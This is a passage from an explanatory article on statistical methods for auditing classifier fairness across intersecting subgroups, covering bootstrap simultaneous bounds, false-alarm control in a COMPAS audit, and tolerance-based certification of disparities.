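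Empirical Bayes was about as accurate as structured regression, but Herlihy and colleagues know of no standard way to compute confidence intervals for it. Structured regression's intervals were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones and contained the true value about as often as they should. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) similarly argues that Bayesian models may be more accurate than simple estimates but don't allow the same statistical and ethical evaluation as a confidence interval.

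Borrowing information from broader groups works badly when disparities cancel out within those groups. In the running example, black people and women each have an acceptance rate of 50%. If the sample contained only six black women, borrowing would pull their estimated acceptance rate towards 50% and hide the fact that the classifier rejects all of them.

Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation between groups in AUROC or false negative rate. They stress that the false negative rate result is not evidence of equal performance, because the intervals were very wide and the sample was too small to settle the question.

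### Confidence bounds for every subgroup at once

An auditor may want to report a range for every subgroup instead of testing only the worst. If each range has a 5% chance of being wrong, many of them will be. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to produce bounds that all hold together with a chosen probability, such as 95%:

1. Draw a random sample of the same size from the data, with repeats allowed.
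2. For every subgroup, compare the gap in this sample with the gap in the original data, and rescale the difference according to the subgroup's size.
3. Record the largest rescaled difference.
4. Repeat many times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values to set every subgroup's margin of error.

Small subgroups get wider margins. Without the rescaling, their noise would make the margins uselessly wide for everyone else.

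The guarantee covers any class of subgroups with a finite VC dimension, such as halfspaces, but it is exact only in large samples. In simulations, bounds meant to hold simultaneously 90% of the time did so in about 82–84% of trials with 100 people and 88–91% of trials with 1,600.

The method is also slow when there are many subgroups, because it has to check each one in every bootstrap sample. Cherian and Candès offer a faster version that only certifies whether a gap exceeds a chosen tolerance. Its score is a sum of one term per person, so some searches can find the maximum without listing every subgroup. However, this version has less power to certify small groups.

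For an audit that flags possible problems, Cherian and Candès accept some false alarms but limit the share of flags expected to be wrong. They set that limit at 10% when they audited the COMPAS data on 6,781 defendants, checking intersections of race, sex and age. They first looked for subgroups with a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above average. They flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25, and among African-American defendants they traced the disparity to the younger ones. For low positive predictive value, they flagged only women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

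A tolerance is useful because, with enough data, even a trivial gap differs significantly from zero. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, calculate a lower confidence bound for the gap and certify a violation only if the bound exceeds the tolerance. Suppose a classifier accepts 50% of people overall and 40% of a subgroup, and the tolerance is 5 points. By a normal approximation, the 95% lower bound is 6 points for a subgroup of 400, which is enough to certify a violation. For a subgroup of 100 it is 2 points, which shows a disparity but not one above the tolerance. For a subgroup of 40 it is zero. These figures assume that the auditor chose the subgroup before seeing the data.

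Tang and colleagues also provide more sensitive tests for early screening. These miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms near the tolerance. When an auditor certifies violations in several groups, Tang and colleagues' guarantee on the share of false alarms covers only groups that don't overlap, so it doesn't apply to an audit of both women and black women. Cherian and Candès prove their guarantee for overlapping groups when each person's result is a yes or no, as with false positives. Both methods require a metric that is an average over people. AUROC isn't such an average, so an auditor who searches by AUROC needs a method such as SubROC's held-out test.
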